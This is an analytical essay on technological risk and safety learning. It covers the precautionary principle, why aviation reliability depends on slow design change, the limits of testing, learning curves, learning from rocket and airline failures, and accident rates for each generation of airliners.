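Many treaties and laws express the case for prevention in the precautionary principle, which Wildavsky criticised. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, which a United Nations conference adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Under this version, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

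The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version forbids every course of action, because there are risks on all sides. His example in *The Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, is nuclear power. The principle forbids reactors because one might have a catastrophic accident, but it also forbids going without them, because a country without reactors will probably burn fossil fuels, which warm the climate. *The Problems with Precaution* (2011) quotes Sunstein's conclusion that the principle "bans what it simultaneously requires". The objection has little force against the Rio version, which rules out only one excuse for delay and already takes costs into account.

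Defenders of a stronger principle have replied by limiting it to the worst dangers. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too cautious. Someone following it would choose an option worth either 6 or 7 over one worth either 5 or 15, however unlikely the 5 is. Gardiner would therefore use maximin only when four conditions hold: people can't reliably estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

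The pause in gene splicing fits these conditions fairly well. In 1974 nobody could estimate the chance of an epidemic, an epidemic would have been unacceptable, and the scientists who knew the work best took the threat seriously. The potential gains were large, which seems to break the second condition, but a pause of a few years only postponed them. A permanent ban would have been much harder to justify.

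In other cases it isn't obvious which choice is more cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate would harm animals that drink there, a loss of 5 units, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. Some scientists think the chemical will save the lake, others that the lake will recover without it, and others that the lake will die either way. The worst outcome is a loss of 17 if people treat the lake and it still dies, but only 12 if they do nothing, so under maximin they should do nothing. Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares each outcome with the best that people could have achieved if they had known which scientists were right. The most they could regret is 5 units if they treat the lake and 7 if they don't, so under this rule they should treat it.

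Gardiner's limits help most when only one option could end in catastrophe. They don't settle Sunstein's example if both a reactor accident and a much warmer climate would be unacceptable. People would then have to judge which is worse and how likely each is, but Gardiner's first condition is that they can't reliably estimate the likelihood.

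## The case for slow change in design

Aviation regulators must decide whether a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, and their estimates of very rare failures have mostly turned out to be right. Nuclear regulators use similar methods, but major reactor accidents have happened far more often than officially estimated. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that aviation succeeds because airliners change slowly. Experience with one design is good evidence about the next only if the two are nearly the same. He later developed the argument in his book *Rational Accidents*.

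### What testing can show

The FAA requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for more than a billion flight hours, on average, before it fails. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The overall risk is higher because an airliner has many such systems.

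Nobody can test a system for a billion hours. A single copy would take about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies running day and night would take more than 11 years. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that cost rarely allows a manufacturer to test more than ten copies at once.

Even a billion hours without a failure would be limited evidence that a system will keep working. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if all we know about a system is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a billion hours, the chance of another billion is one half. After 1,000 hours, a more realistic length for a test, the chance of another million is about one in 1,000.

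Fixing faults during testing makes software more reliable, but far too slowly for flight control. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. By the sixth bug, the program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. If progress continued at the same pace, the researchers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for a flight-control system, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Later bugs take longer to find because the ones that cause frequent failures tend to appear first.

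Engineers therefore test the parts of a system and calculate the reliability of the whole. Where one part backs up another, as with the two pumps, they usually assume that the parts fail independently. That assumption can be wrong. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so an aircraft that loses one jet engine to a bird is more likely than usual to lose another.

It is also hard to know whether a test is realistic enough. To find out whether an engine can survive a bird strike, the FAA has testers fire birds into it from a cannon while it runs at full power. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Every test leaves something out, and nobody can be certain that the omission doesn't matter. De Havilland, for example, thought it harmless to run its fatigue test on a Comet cabin section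 that had already been through a strength test.

Small omissions matter more as the required reliability rises. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains that engineers who want a system to fail only once in 10,000 hours must allow for anything likely to happen in 10,000 hours. To make the system ten times more reliable, they must allow for events ten times rarer. For a system that fails only once in a billion hours, they must consider combinations of circumstances that probably nobody has ever seen.

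Faster computers now let engineers run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier article in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still found that the requirements for some systems were beyond what anyone could demonstrate before use. As simulated hours increase, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is accurate. Bishop, writing on safety-critical software, reports a common view that realistic testing can demonstrate a rate of about one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, which is at least 10,000 times worse than the aviation standard. Littlewood and Strigini reject any single limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can afford.

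### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Airliners still seem to meet the standard. Manufacturers sell thousands of nearly identical aircraft, many of which fly for most of the day, so the industry eventually builds up enough hours to check the predictions. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that somebody who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach even odds of dying in a crash, a risk of about one in 10 million per flight. Few of the crashes come from mechanical failure.

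Officially, regulators predict the reliability of a new airliner from tests and calculations. Downer thinks that in practice they look at how earlier airliners have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes won't reduce reliability, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable. This requires a long service record and small changes between designs. To improve on the record, manufacturers also need thorough accident investigations. Boeing, for instance, keeps a volume of lessons from service that its engineers consult when they begin a new design.

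Investigation matters because some accidents result from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, calls such accidents *epistemic accidents* and gives the Aloha Airlines accident of 1988 as an example. The aircraft's aluminium cracked because of manufacturing flaws, a particular arrangement of rivets and the salty air of the Pacific islands, which the designers had never tested together. Perrow's system accidents need several failures at once, but a single mistaken belief can cause an epistemic accident. Once investigators correct the belief, the same accident becomes avoidable.

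But the lessons are often very specific. What engineers learn about one arrangement of rivets may be useless for an aircraft without it. So a manufacturer that keeps its designs stable lengthens *T*, how long a lesson stays relevant.

This restraint is costly. Composite materials make an aircraft lighter, as do fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces with electronic ones. Airlines stood to save a lot of fuel from both, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. Downer also mentions the B-2 bomber, whose body blends into its wings. An airliner of that shape might fly further on less fuel, but manufacturers had kept to the usual tube with wings.

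Airlines could be cautious partly because military crews took many of the early risks. *航空機事故に見る技術的リスクとその克服* ("Overcoming Technological Risk"; Oyama, 2022) gives a rate of 55 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for US military jets in 1950, a year in which 227 pilots died. An industry with no one to go first would have to expose its own customers to those risks or do without the innovation.

### Concorde and nuclear reactors

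The supersonic Concorde was a large step in airliner design. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of other airliners, and needed a new wing shape, unusual landing gear and heat-resistant alloys. It flew from 1976 to 2003 with one serious accident, the crash of an Air France Concorde near Paris in July 2000. But only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in total. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

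Concorde's one accident is statistically compatible with a true rate between about one in 9,000 flights and one in 2 million. Even the lowest rate in that range is higher than one in 10 million, although the comparison is rough because ordinary airliners were also less safe when Concorde entered service. The cause of the accident fits Downer's argument less well. One contributing factor was that Concorde's engines shared housings, which regulations forbid on other airliners, so regulators already knew about that danger and had made an exception.

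Nuclear power has too little operating experience to use aviation's method. If all of the roughly 400 commercial reactors that existed in 2011 had run for 60 years without an accident, they would have accumulated about 210 million hours of operation. Downer calculates that even this perfect record would provide only about a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability that the US regulator requires.

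The actual operating record of nuclear reactors is shorter, and it covers many different designs. Some reactors use ordinary water under pressure, others boil it, and others use gas or heavy water. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said those accidents had little bearing on other plants because the designs were different. Downer replies that, by the same reasoning, accident-free years at one plant have little bearing on the safety of others.

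Downer therefore thinks governments should stop treating calculated odds of a meltdown as established facts. They should study what a major accident would do, plan evacuations for one, and reconsider building several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the rest. Wildavsky called measures of this kind resilience, but Downer recommends them because he thinks nobody can know how well prevention has worked.

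### Collingridge's dilemma

While Downer's argument is about predicting failures, the British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge was more concerned with whether people can still change a technology once they know what is wrong with it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what others now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. When a technology is new, people can easily control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know about the harms, but by then "control has become costly and slow", in the words Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people and institutions have by then adapted to the technology, and some have an interest in keeping it.

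Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little harm in the meantime, and if they can undo it at low cost. These criteria favour small units, short construction times and low sunk costs (money that can't be recovered if plans change), and count against technologies that depend on expensive, specialised infrastructure. Collingridge also wanted people to keep alternatives available and to prefer systems that still work tolerably well if a forecast is wrong.

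Suppose a country needs ten units of electricity supply and its preferred design has a fault that appears after a year of use. If it builds one large plant over ten years, it discovers the fault in year 11, after spending all the money. If it starts a small plant every year and each takes two years to build, it discovers the fault at the end of year three, when it has started only three. It can then build the other seven to a better design. Small units don't help if the country starts all ten at once, because every plant will have the same fault.

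Collingridge's advice to keep several technologies in use, which Wildavsky also recommended for energy, conflicts in part with Downer's, because a country that follows it gains less experience with each technology. Four hundred reactors of one design would provide ten times as much experience with it as 40 would, but a design fault could affect all 400.

Airlines largely avoid this conflict because there are enough aircraft for several types to build up long records. Regulators can also ground one type while passengers travel on others, as they did with the Comet in 1954 and Concorde in 2000. Shutting down every reactor of one type is harder in a country that gets much of its electricity from them.

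### When a larger step is safer

Slow change can also preserve a hazard that a new design would remove. The Bhopal plant stored large amounts of the chemical that leaked. According to a book review in American Scientist, storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had piped the chemical straight to the next stage of production, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms. Gradual improvements to tanks and valves could hardly have reduced the danger as much.

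Downer's doubts about testing apply less to a change like this, because a limit on the possible damage is much easier to establish than a very low probability. It doesn't take a billion hours of experience to know that a plant containing a few kilograms of poison can't release tonnes of it. The review also mentions reactor designs whose fuel withstands high temperatures and loses heat too quickly to melt. The benefit of these designs is less certain, since engineers still need tests and models to show how the fuel will behave, and a new reactor may have other faults.

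Aviation has sometimes taken large steps. Fielding, in *What can go wrong?*, a chapter of a textbook on aircraft design, says that designers naturally trust proven layouts but gives the jet engine as an example of revolutionary change. According to Oyama, accidents were common while manufacturers tried out different jets and became much rarer once manufacturers settled on a *dominant design*, a basic form that both makers and users accept. He thinks no reactor design is as stable as the design of jet aircraft. This history suggests a weaker version of Downer's view, in which an industry takes an occasional large step and then changes little until it has learned from the results. This approach is reasonable if society can bear the accidents that follow the large step, but accidents would be much harder to accept from reactors than from early jets.

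Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, instead attributes aviation's success to the FAA's insistence on full-scale, pass-or-fail tests of prototypes. He argues that aircraft engineers are far from cautious. They thin the skin until it carries a large fraction of the stress that would break it, and they run engines so close to their limits that the builder has to monitor them in flight. The FAA's tests probably remove many common faults, but they can't explain a rate of one failure in a billion hours, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. Monitoring engines in flight is also a way of learning from service, which is part of Downer's explanation.

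A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a small step. Downer treats composite materials as a cautious innovation because the military had used them first, but acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers called the change radical. GlobalSpec's *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation* notes that engineers made metal structures safe through trial and error, and that very little of what they learned applies to composites. If people judge the size of a step only after seeing whether it led to accidents, Downer's theory will fit any safety record.

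Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. They also showed that even when products are similar, a short run of successes proves little about the next one. If a company's first *n* designs have all been reliable enough, and there are no other grounds for confidence, the chance that the next design will also be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh design still has a one-in-12 chance of falling short.

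Downer accepts that regulators can't precisely define a "light modification", so they depend partly on the manufacturer's judgement. Boeing's 737 MAX combined an airframe design about 50 years old with large modern engines. Advisor Perspectives' *When Accountants Design Aircraft* (2022) blames flaws in that combination for the crashes that led airlines to ground the aircraft in 2019. Keeping the old airframe made the change look small, but Boeing then had to fit engines that the airframe wasn't designed for. Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design errors and suspects that Boeing's managers had stopped giving engineering judgement enough weight.

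## Whether accident rates fall with experience or with time

Downer's argument assumes that an industry becomes safer by using its technology. Calendar time might matter as well, because materials improve and regulators write new rules even if nobody flies more. The difference is important when a technology spreads quickly, because rapid growth makes it safe sooner if safety comes from use, but mostly puts more people through the dangerous early years if safety comes with time. Researchers study this with a *safety learning curve*, which relates the accident rate to accumulated exposure.

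### The Duffey–Saull model

Romney Duffey of Atomic Energy of Canada and John Saull of the International Federation of Airworthiness proposed one curve for every technology that people operate. They assumed only that people learn from their mistakes as they gain experience. Duffey and Saull (2006), in *Learning Curves in Control Rooms*, give the accident rate *r* after accumulated experience *E* as

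*r*(*E*) = *m* + (*r*₀ − *m*) exp(−*kE*)

Here *r*₀ is the rate at the start, *m* is a minimum that no amount of experience removes, and *k* measures how fast people learn. The formula solves d*r*/d*E* = −*k*(*r* − *m*). Each unit of experience removes the same fraction of the gap between the current rate and the minimum, so the gap halves every 0.69/*k* units.

Duffey and Saull (2009), in *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk*, use US oil spills as one example, measuring experience by the tonnes of oil shipped into and out of the country. Between 1973 and 2000 there were about 8,700 spills of more than 1,000 gallons. The fitted curve starts at 0.42 spills per million tonnes and falls towards a minimum of 0.018, and the gap between the curve and that minimum halves with every 15 billion tonnes shipped.

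Duffey and Saull fitted similar curves to car crashes, coal-mining accidents, heart surgery, near misses between airliners and much else. In *Errors in technological systems* (2003), they concluded that all their data, some of it covering about 200 years, followed universal learning curves. They put the minimum rate at about one error or accident every 200,000 hours.

Economists usually describe falling production costs with a different formula, the power law *r* = *aE*^(−*b*), where *a* is the rate after one unit of experience. Each doubling of experience reduces the rate by the same fraction, which is 29 per cent if *b* is 0.5. A power law has no minimum, but progress slows as experience accumulates. Going from 100 million flights to 200 million reduces the rate by the same fraction as going from one million to two million.

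In the Duffey–Saull model, by contrast, each flight closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, from the first to the millionth. That seems too optimistic for technologies with many different faults, because the later faults take longer to find, as with the software bugs Butler and Finelli described. The power law fits this pattern better. But both formulas can fit a short record closely, and a good fit to either doesn't show that experience caused the improvement.

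### Doubts about the fitted curves

Some of Duffey and Saull's evidence is weaker than it looks. One of their curves combines British merchant ships and fishing boats from 1994 to 2004. They counted no experience from before 1994. Britain had about 10,000 fishing boats and 1,000 merchant ships, so the fishing fleet accumulated ship-years about ten times as fast. The merchant ships had more accidents per vessel and make up the steep early part of the curve, while the fishing boats make up most of the flat part. Much of the apparent learning could be a difference between the two kinds of ship.

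Another curve, for 510 American ships of over 500 tons that sank between 1800 and 1971, seems to fall because of how it was calculated. The records include only ships that sank, so Duffey and Saull measured experience by how long each one had lasted. A ship that sank after two years counts as one loss per two ship-years, and one that sank after 34 years counts as one loss per 34 ship-years. If the curve runs from the youngest ship to the oldest, it has to fall, whether or not sailors learned anything.

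The result also depends on the unit of experience. Duffey and Saull's minimum for British ships is one accident per 175,000 ship-hours, which they thought remarkably close to the minimum in other industries. If they had counted crew hours instead, the rate for a ship with a crew of 20 would have been 20 times lower. *How Good Is Good*, a 2002 conference paper on using learning curves to track safety, acknowledges that the choice of measure can affect whether an organisation seems to meet its targets.

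Changes in reporting can also distort a curve. Reported airline incidents rose substantially after the FAA introduced a computerised surveillance system in 1984, according to *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002). Anyone who plotted incidents across that year might have concluded that airlines were becoming more dangerous.

Even with perfect records, the effects of experience and time are hard to separate because the two usually increase together. If ships carry about the same amount of oil every year, a graph of spills against the total shipped so far has the same shape as a graph of spills against the date. Stricter rules or better navigation equipment could then produce the same curve as learning by crews.

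Duffey and Saull wrote that the shift from sail to steam and from wood to steel had not affected the rate at which ships sank, which they put at about one per 1,000 ship-years for two centuries. If they are right, even very large design changes might do little harm, contrary to Downer's view. But the American records don't show how many ships were afloat, so they can't be used to calculate a true loss rate for any period. Insurers did record the size of the world fleet from 1972 to 1998. About 3,000 ships sank in those years out of some 30,000 afloat at any time, or nearly four per 1,000 ship-years. In their 2006 paper, Duffey and Saull had expected error rates to follow the curve "unless dramatic technology shifts occur".

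### What airlines learn from

Comparing organisations that have different amounts of experience on the same date can separate the effect of experience from that of time. Haunschild and Sullivan did this for 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They tested whether an airline's recent accidents and incidents predicted fewer the following year, after allowing for its size, age and profits and for the experience of the whole industry. The main results held when they allowed for the calendar year instead.

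Airlines had fewer accidents and incidents after a bad period, but the effect was small. The average rate was about four events per 100,000 departures, and a one-standard-deviation increase in an airline's count of recent events went with about 0.2 fewer. The variety of causes mattered much more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within each event went with 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events went with 1.7 fewer.

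An executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why variety among accidents might help an airline learn. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the aircraft and had an accident. Within a year, its maintenance workers forgot to replace covers on two engines, and both engines lost their oil in flight. The airline might have blamed the person responsible if only one of these accidents had happened, but after both it noticed that it was pressing everyone to get flights out on time.

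This benefit was largely confined to specialist airlines, which flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the whole industry accumulated miles. Haunschild and Sullivan noted that this improvement could come from better technology and new regulations as well as lessons from other airlines, so for these airlines the study doesn't separate the effect of experience from that of time.

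An airline's record will also often improve by chance after a few unusually bad years. Haunschild and Sullivan thought this was unlikely to explain one of their narrower results, about accidents with a single cause, but it could still account for some of the small effect of past events.

### Failed rockets and a flaw in the statistics

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied rocket launches, which fail often and publicly, and concluded that organisations learn more from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

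Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated only briefly. The following January, the same kind of foam loss led to the destruction of Columbia and the deaths of its seven crew. A commission then reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA had recorded the foam loss from Atlantis, which was a precursor in the strict sense, but there seemed little reason to pursue it because the mission had succeeded.

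The statistical evidence for learning from failure is less secure. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested the usual method, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. They simulated an organisation that made 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1 per cent chance of failing, so there was no learning to find. In most of 1,000 such simulations, the method still indicated statistically significant learning from failure.

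The reason is that after each failure, the number of past successes grows while the number of past failures stays the same, until another attempt fails. Among attempts with the same number of past failures, the one that fails is therefore always the one with the most past successes. Under this method, this pattern counts as evidence that successes make people careless and failures make them careful.

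Bennett and Snyder named both the launch study and the airline study as examples of this general approach. They didn't claim to refute either, because each differs from the standard method in ways that may reduce the problem. The airline study is probably less vulnerable, since Haunschild and Sullivan counted failures over only three years and didn't count successes directly.

Bennett and Snyder then applied a more reliable method to nearly 112,000 liver transplants performed in the United States between 1989 and 2011. They looked at how a hospital's next patient fared after one died within a day of the operation. The next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an overall risk of about 1 per cent, whereas it should have fallen if the staff had learned from the death. The estimate is imprecise, and the staff may not have had time to learn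 anything before the next operation, but deaths among the ten previous patients didn't predict better results either.

Su, Yang and Sweeting's *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (2026) provides better evidence that practice makes rockets more reliable. It covers 1,934 government launches from 1985 to 2024 and measures a rocket's experience by how many times its family had flown in the previous two years, whether or not those flights succeeded. Doubling the number of recent flights reduced the chance of failure by about a third. For the 122 launches of the American Atlas V and Delta IV rockets, the model predicts 3.7 failures, or 2.6 if each rocket had twice as much recent experience.

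The result was much the same when Su and colleagues allowed for the number of years since each rocket family was introduced. Rocket families of the same age therefore differed in reliability according to how often they had recently flown, which is hard to explain by time alone. Governments may also prefer rockets they already think reliable, but the estimate hardly changed when Su and colleagues modelled how governments choose rockets.

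### Forgetting, and the speed of repetition

Su and colleagues counted only two years of launches because organisations lose knowledge as experienced people leave, suppliers change, and procedures drift. Haunschild and Sullivan likewise got a better fit from three years of an airline's accidents than from its whole record, with last year's accidents counting three times as much as those of three years ago.

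Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year launch organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, half the knowledge from a failure would be lost in about six years, and half the knowledge from a success in about eight months. These estimates come from the same kind of model that Bennett and Snyder criticised, so the exact figures deserve little confidence.

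Forgetting might explain why some accident rates stop falling. If an organisation learns one lesson a year and keeps 89 per cent of its knowledge from each year to the next, its knowledge will level off at about nine lessons, because by then it forgets as much each year as it learns. The minimum accident rate that Duffey and Saull describe as permanent may reflect a similar balance, in which case better records or training could lower it.

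If a rocket flies only once every three years, its operators may therefore never gain much experience with it, however long it stays in service. In *Take Your Time?* (2022), Desai and Madsen tested how the pace of orbital launches from 1957 to 2017 affected learning. Organisations generally learned more when they launched again sooner, but novel or complex launches, and launches soon after a failure, benefited from a slower pace. That suggests flying a familiar design often and taking more time over a new one, which is close to what Downer thinks airlines do.

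### When use grows faster than lessons arrive

The number of accidents per year can rise even as the accident rate falls. Suppose the rate follows the power law and use grows exponentially. Yearly exposure is then a fixed proportion of accumulated exposure *E*, so the number of accidents per year is proportional to *E* × *E*^(−*b*), or *E*^(1−*b*). If *b* is less than 1, yearly accidents rise as the technology spreads. With *b* = 0.5, an industry that had eight accidents in a year of one million flights would later have 16 in a year of four million, which is half the rate per flight.

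Rockets seem to fall in this range, since a one-third reduction in failures for each doubling of launches corresponds to a *b* of about 0.6, if recent launches can stand in for accumulated ones. Under the Duffey–Saull model, yearly accidents may fall for a time, but once the accident rate is near its minimum, they grow in proportion to use.

Each user is still better off in this illustration, and fast growth brings the improvement sooner. With *b* = 0.5, the accident rate falls by about 2 per cent a year if accumulated exposure doubles every 15 years, and by 29 per cent a year if it doubles every year. But this assumes that people learn from each accident immediately.

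The second illustration adds the learning lag. Suppose accumulated exposure doubles every *D* years and the lag is *L* years. Accumulated exposure *L* years ago was 2^(−*L*/*D*) of what it is now. The share of all experience that is too recent to have yielded lessons is therefore

1 − 2^(−*L*/*D*)

With a lag of four years, about the same as the Comet's, the results are:

| Exposure doubles every | Experience too recent to have yielded lessons | Growth in exposure during the lag |
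|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 17% | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 94% | 16 times |

People have had time to learn from most of the slow-growing industry's experience, but from almost none of the fast-growing industry's. A fault that enters use today will also spread much further in the fast-growing industry before a fix arrives.

Combining the two illustrations shows how much the lag raises the accident rate. If only the older experience reduces the rate and *b* is 0.5, the rate in the slow-growing industry is about 10 per cent higher than it would be without a lag. In the fast-growing industry, people still learn and the rate falls by 29 per cent a year, but at every stage it is four times as high as it would be without a lag.

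A real lag might shorten as use grows, because faults would show up sooner, but the later steps may not speed up. Once British regulators knew the cause of the Comet crashes, for example, more flights would not obviously have made them change their rule any faster.

### When old experience stops being relevant

Both formulas treat all experience as equally useful, so they leave out changes in design. Suppose only a quarter of past experience applies to a new design. With *b* = 0.5, the accident rate doubles when everyone switches. Getting back to the old rate takes new exposure equal to three-quarters of the previous total. That would take about 12 years if exposure doubled every 15 years, and about ten months if it doubled every year. With a four-year learning lag, people wouldn't learn the first lessons specific to the new design for four years in either case.

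The figure of a quarter is invented, because nobody can reliably measure how much experience carries over from one design to another.

Industry-wide formulas also hide differences between companies. In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, the largest US airlines had 1.2 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, while medium-sized regional airlines had 8.8. If an industry grows mainly because new and small companies join it, its average safety could get worse even while every company improves. Smooth curves also don't allow for sudden changes, such as the reforms that followed major nuclear accidents.

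The steady arrival of new designs may have kept the overall failure rate of rockets from falling. Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures*, report that more than 5 per cent of orbital launches still fail, and that this rate has not significantly improved in fifty years. Yet Su and colleagues found that individual rocket families become more reliable with practice. Both can be true if new families, which fail more often, keep replacing experienced ones. Su and colleagues excluded each family's first year of launches, and only 3.7 per cent of the rest failed. This figure is only roughly comparable with the 5 per cent, because they also excluded commercial launches and small rockets. Airliners allow a more direct test, since there are accident rates for each generation of aircraft.

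## Whether new aircraft types undo earlier learning

Each generation of jet airliners has ended up safer than the one before it. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, which came out in February 2026, sorts Western-built jets for more than 40 passengers into four generations. For each one it gives a fatal accident rate averaged over ten years:

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
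|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Jet engines, simple autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | Boeing 727, Concorde | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers | Boeing 757, 737 MAX | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | Airbus A320, Boeing 787 | 0.04 | 2025 |

The accidents that became rarer were the kinds the new equipment was meant to prevent. In *controlled flight into terrain*, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. Such accidents fell by 87 per cent from generation 2 to generation 3, whose displays show pilots where they are. Fatal losses of control in flight fell by 91 per cent from generation 3 to generation 4, whose computers block commands that would stall or overturn the aircraft.

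These figures can't show whether a new generation starts out less safe than the one it replaces, because Airbus begins each curve in the tenth year of service. By then, the early accidents are either left out or averaged with those of later years.

They also mix the effect of the aircraft with the effect of the date. The last figure for generation 1 covers flying in the 1970s, while the figure for generation 4 covers flying now, with better training, air traffic control and warning systems. According to FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, US airlines flew into terrain 2.8 times a year on average in the five years before 1975. Regulators then required an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets too close to the ground, and between 1975 and 1989 there was roughly one such accident every two years. Most of that improvement came before the first generation 3 aircraft entered service, so adding one alarm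 had made the older designs much safer.

Comparing generations over the same years avoids part of this problem. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) does so for 1991 to 2000, counting all accidents, including those that only damaged the aircraft. The oldest jets had 25.5 accidents per million departures, the second generation 2.7 and the then-current generation 1.8. Early widebodies, such as the first Boeing 747s, were newer than the second generation but had a higher rate, 4.8. Airbus includes those widebodies in generation 2, so its figures don't show their rate separately.

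Airbus's table also covers the same ten years for generations 3 and 4, and generation 4's accident rate is still less than a third of generation 3's. Some of that gap may come from differences between the airlines that fly them. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its own aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4's flights in 2025. It puts the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, in generation 3 because of the aircraft's older control system. That is defensible, and the two MAX crashes add only about 0.01 to generation 3's rate.

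Airbus leaves out the Boeing 787 that lost engine thrust and crashed after take-off in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the accident. Generation 4 aircraft made roughly 165 million flights in the ten years to 2025, so a rate of 0.04 per million flights means about seven fatal accidents, and adding the 787 would change the rate only slightly. Airbus's other measure leaves out accidents that killed only people on the ground. That rate is 0.02, or about three accidents, so adding the 787 would raise it by about a third.

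### Accidents in the first years of service

Woch, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of flight safety between different aircraft modifications*, examined whether accident rates rise when a new aircraft version enters service. They sorted US accidents from 1982 to 2007 involving the Boeing 737, 747, 757, 767 and 777 by how long each version had been in service. Accidents per aircraft were 7.16 times as high in a version's first two years as in the following eight. For less serious incidents, the ratio was 4.84.

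Both ratios are probably too high. Woch and colleagues didn't know how many aircraft of each version were flying in the United States, so they assumed it was always about 21 per cent of the world total, the American share of passengers. But American airlines were often the first to buy a new Boeing. If they had taken all the early deliveries, the American fleet would have been nearly five times the estimate, and the calculated early accident rate would be nearly five times too high. Correcting for that alone would cut the accident ratio to about 1.5 and the incident ratio to about one. This is an extreme case, and errors in the later years could have the opposite effect, but the ratios are very sensitive to this assumption. The study also counts accidents per aircraft rather than per flight.

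Boeing's summary offers some evidence against a general rise. The five newest types in it (the A340, A330, 777, 717 and the 737 version before the MAX) had lost no aircraft in accidents by the end of 2000, although some had made fewer than a million flights.

The Boeing 727 did have a bad start. It entered airline service in February 1964, and Time reported that it flew for 19 months and 131 million miles before anything went wrong. On 16 August 1965 a 727 approaching Chicago flew into Lake Michigan, killing all 30 people on board. Another crashed at Cincinnati on 8 November, killing 58, and a third at Salt Lake City three days later, killing 43. The FAA found no pattern and declined to ground the type, according to CNN's *Boeing has been here before* (2019). On 4 February 1966 a fourth 727 crashed into Tokyo Bay with 133 people on board.

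If the average flight covered 500 miles, the 727 had made about 260,000 flights before its first crash. If the growing fleet flew the same distance again over the next six months, the four crashes happened in about 520,000 flights, a rate of nearly eight per million. The best rate that generation 1 jets sustained was around three per million, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (2017). At that rate, a type would have four or more crashes in 520,000 flights about one time in 13, so the count alone is only suggestive.

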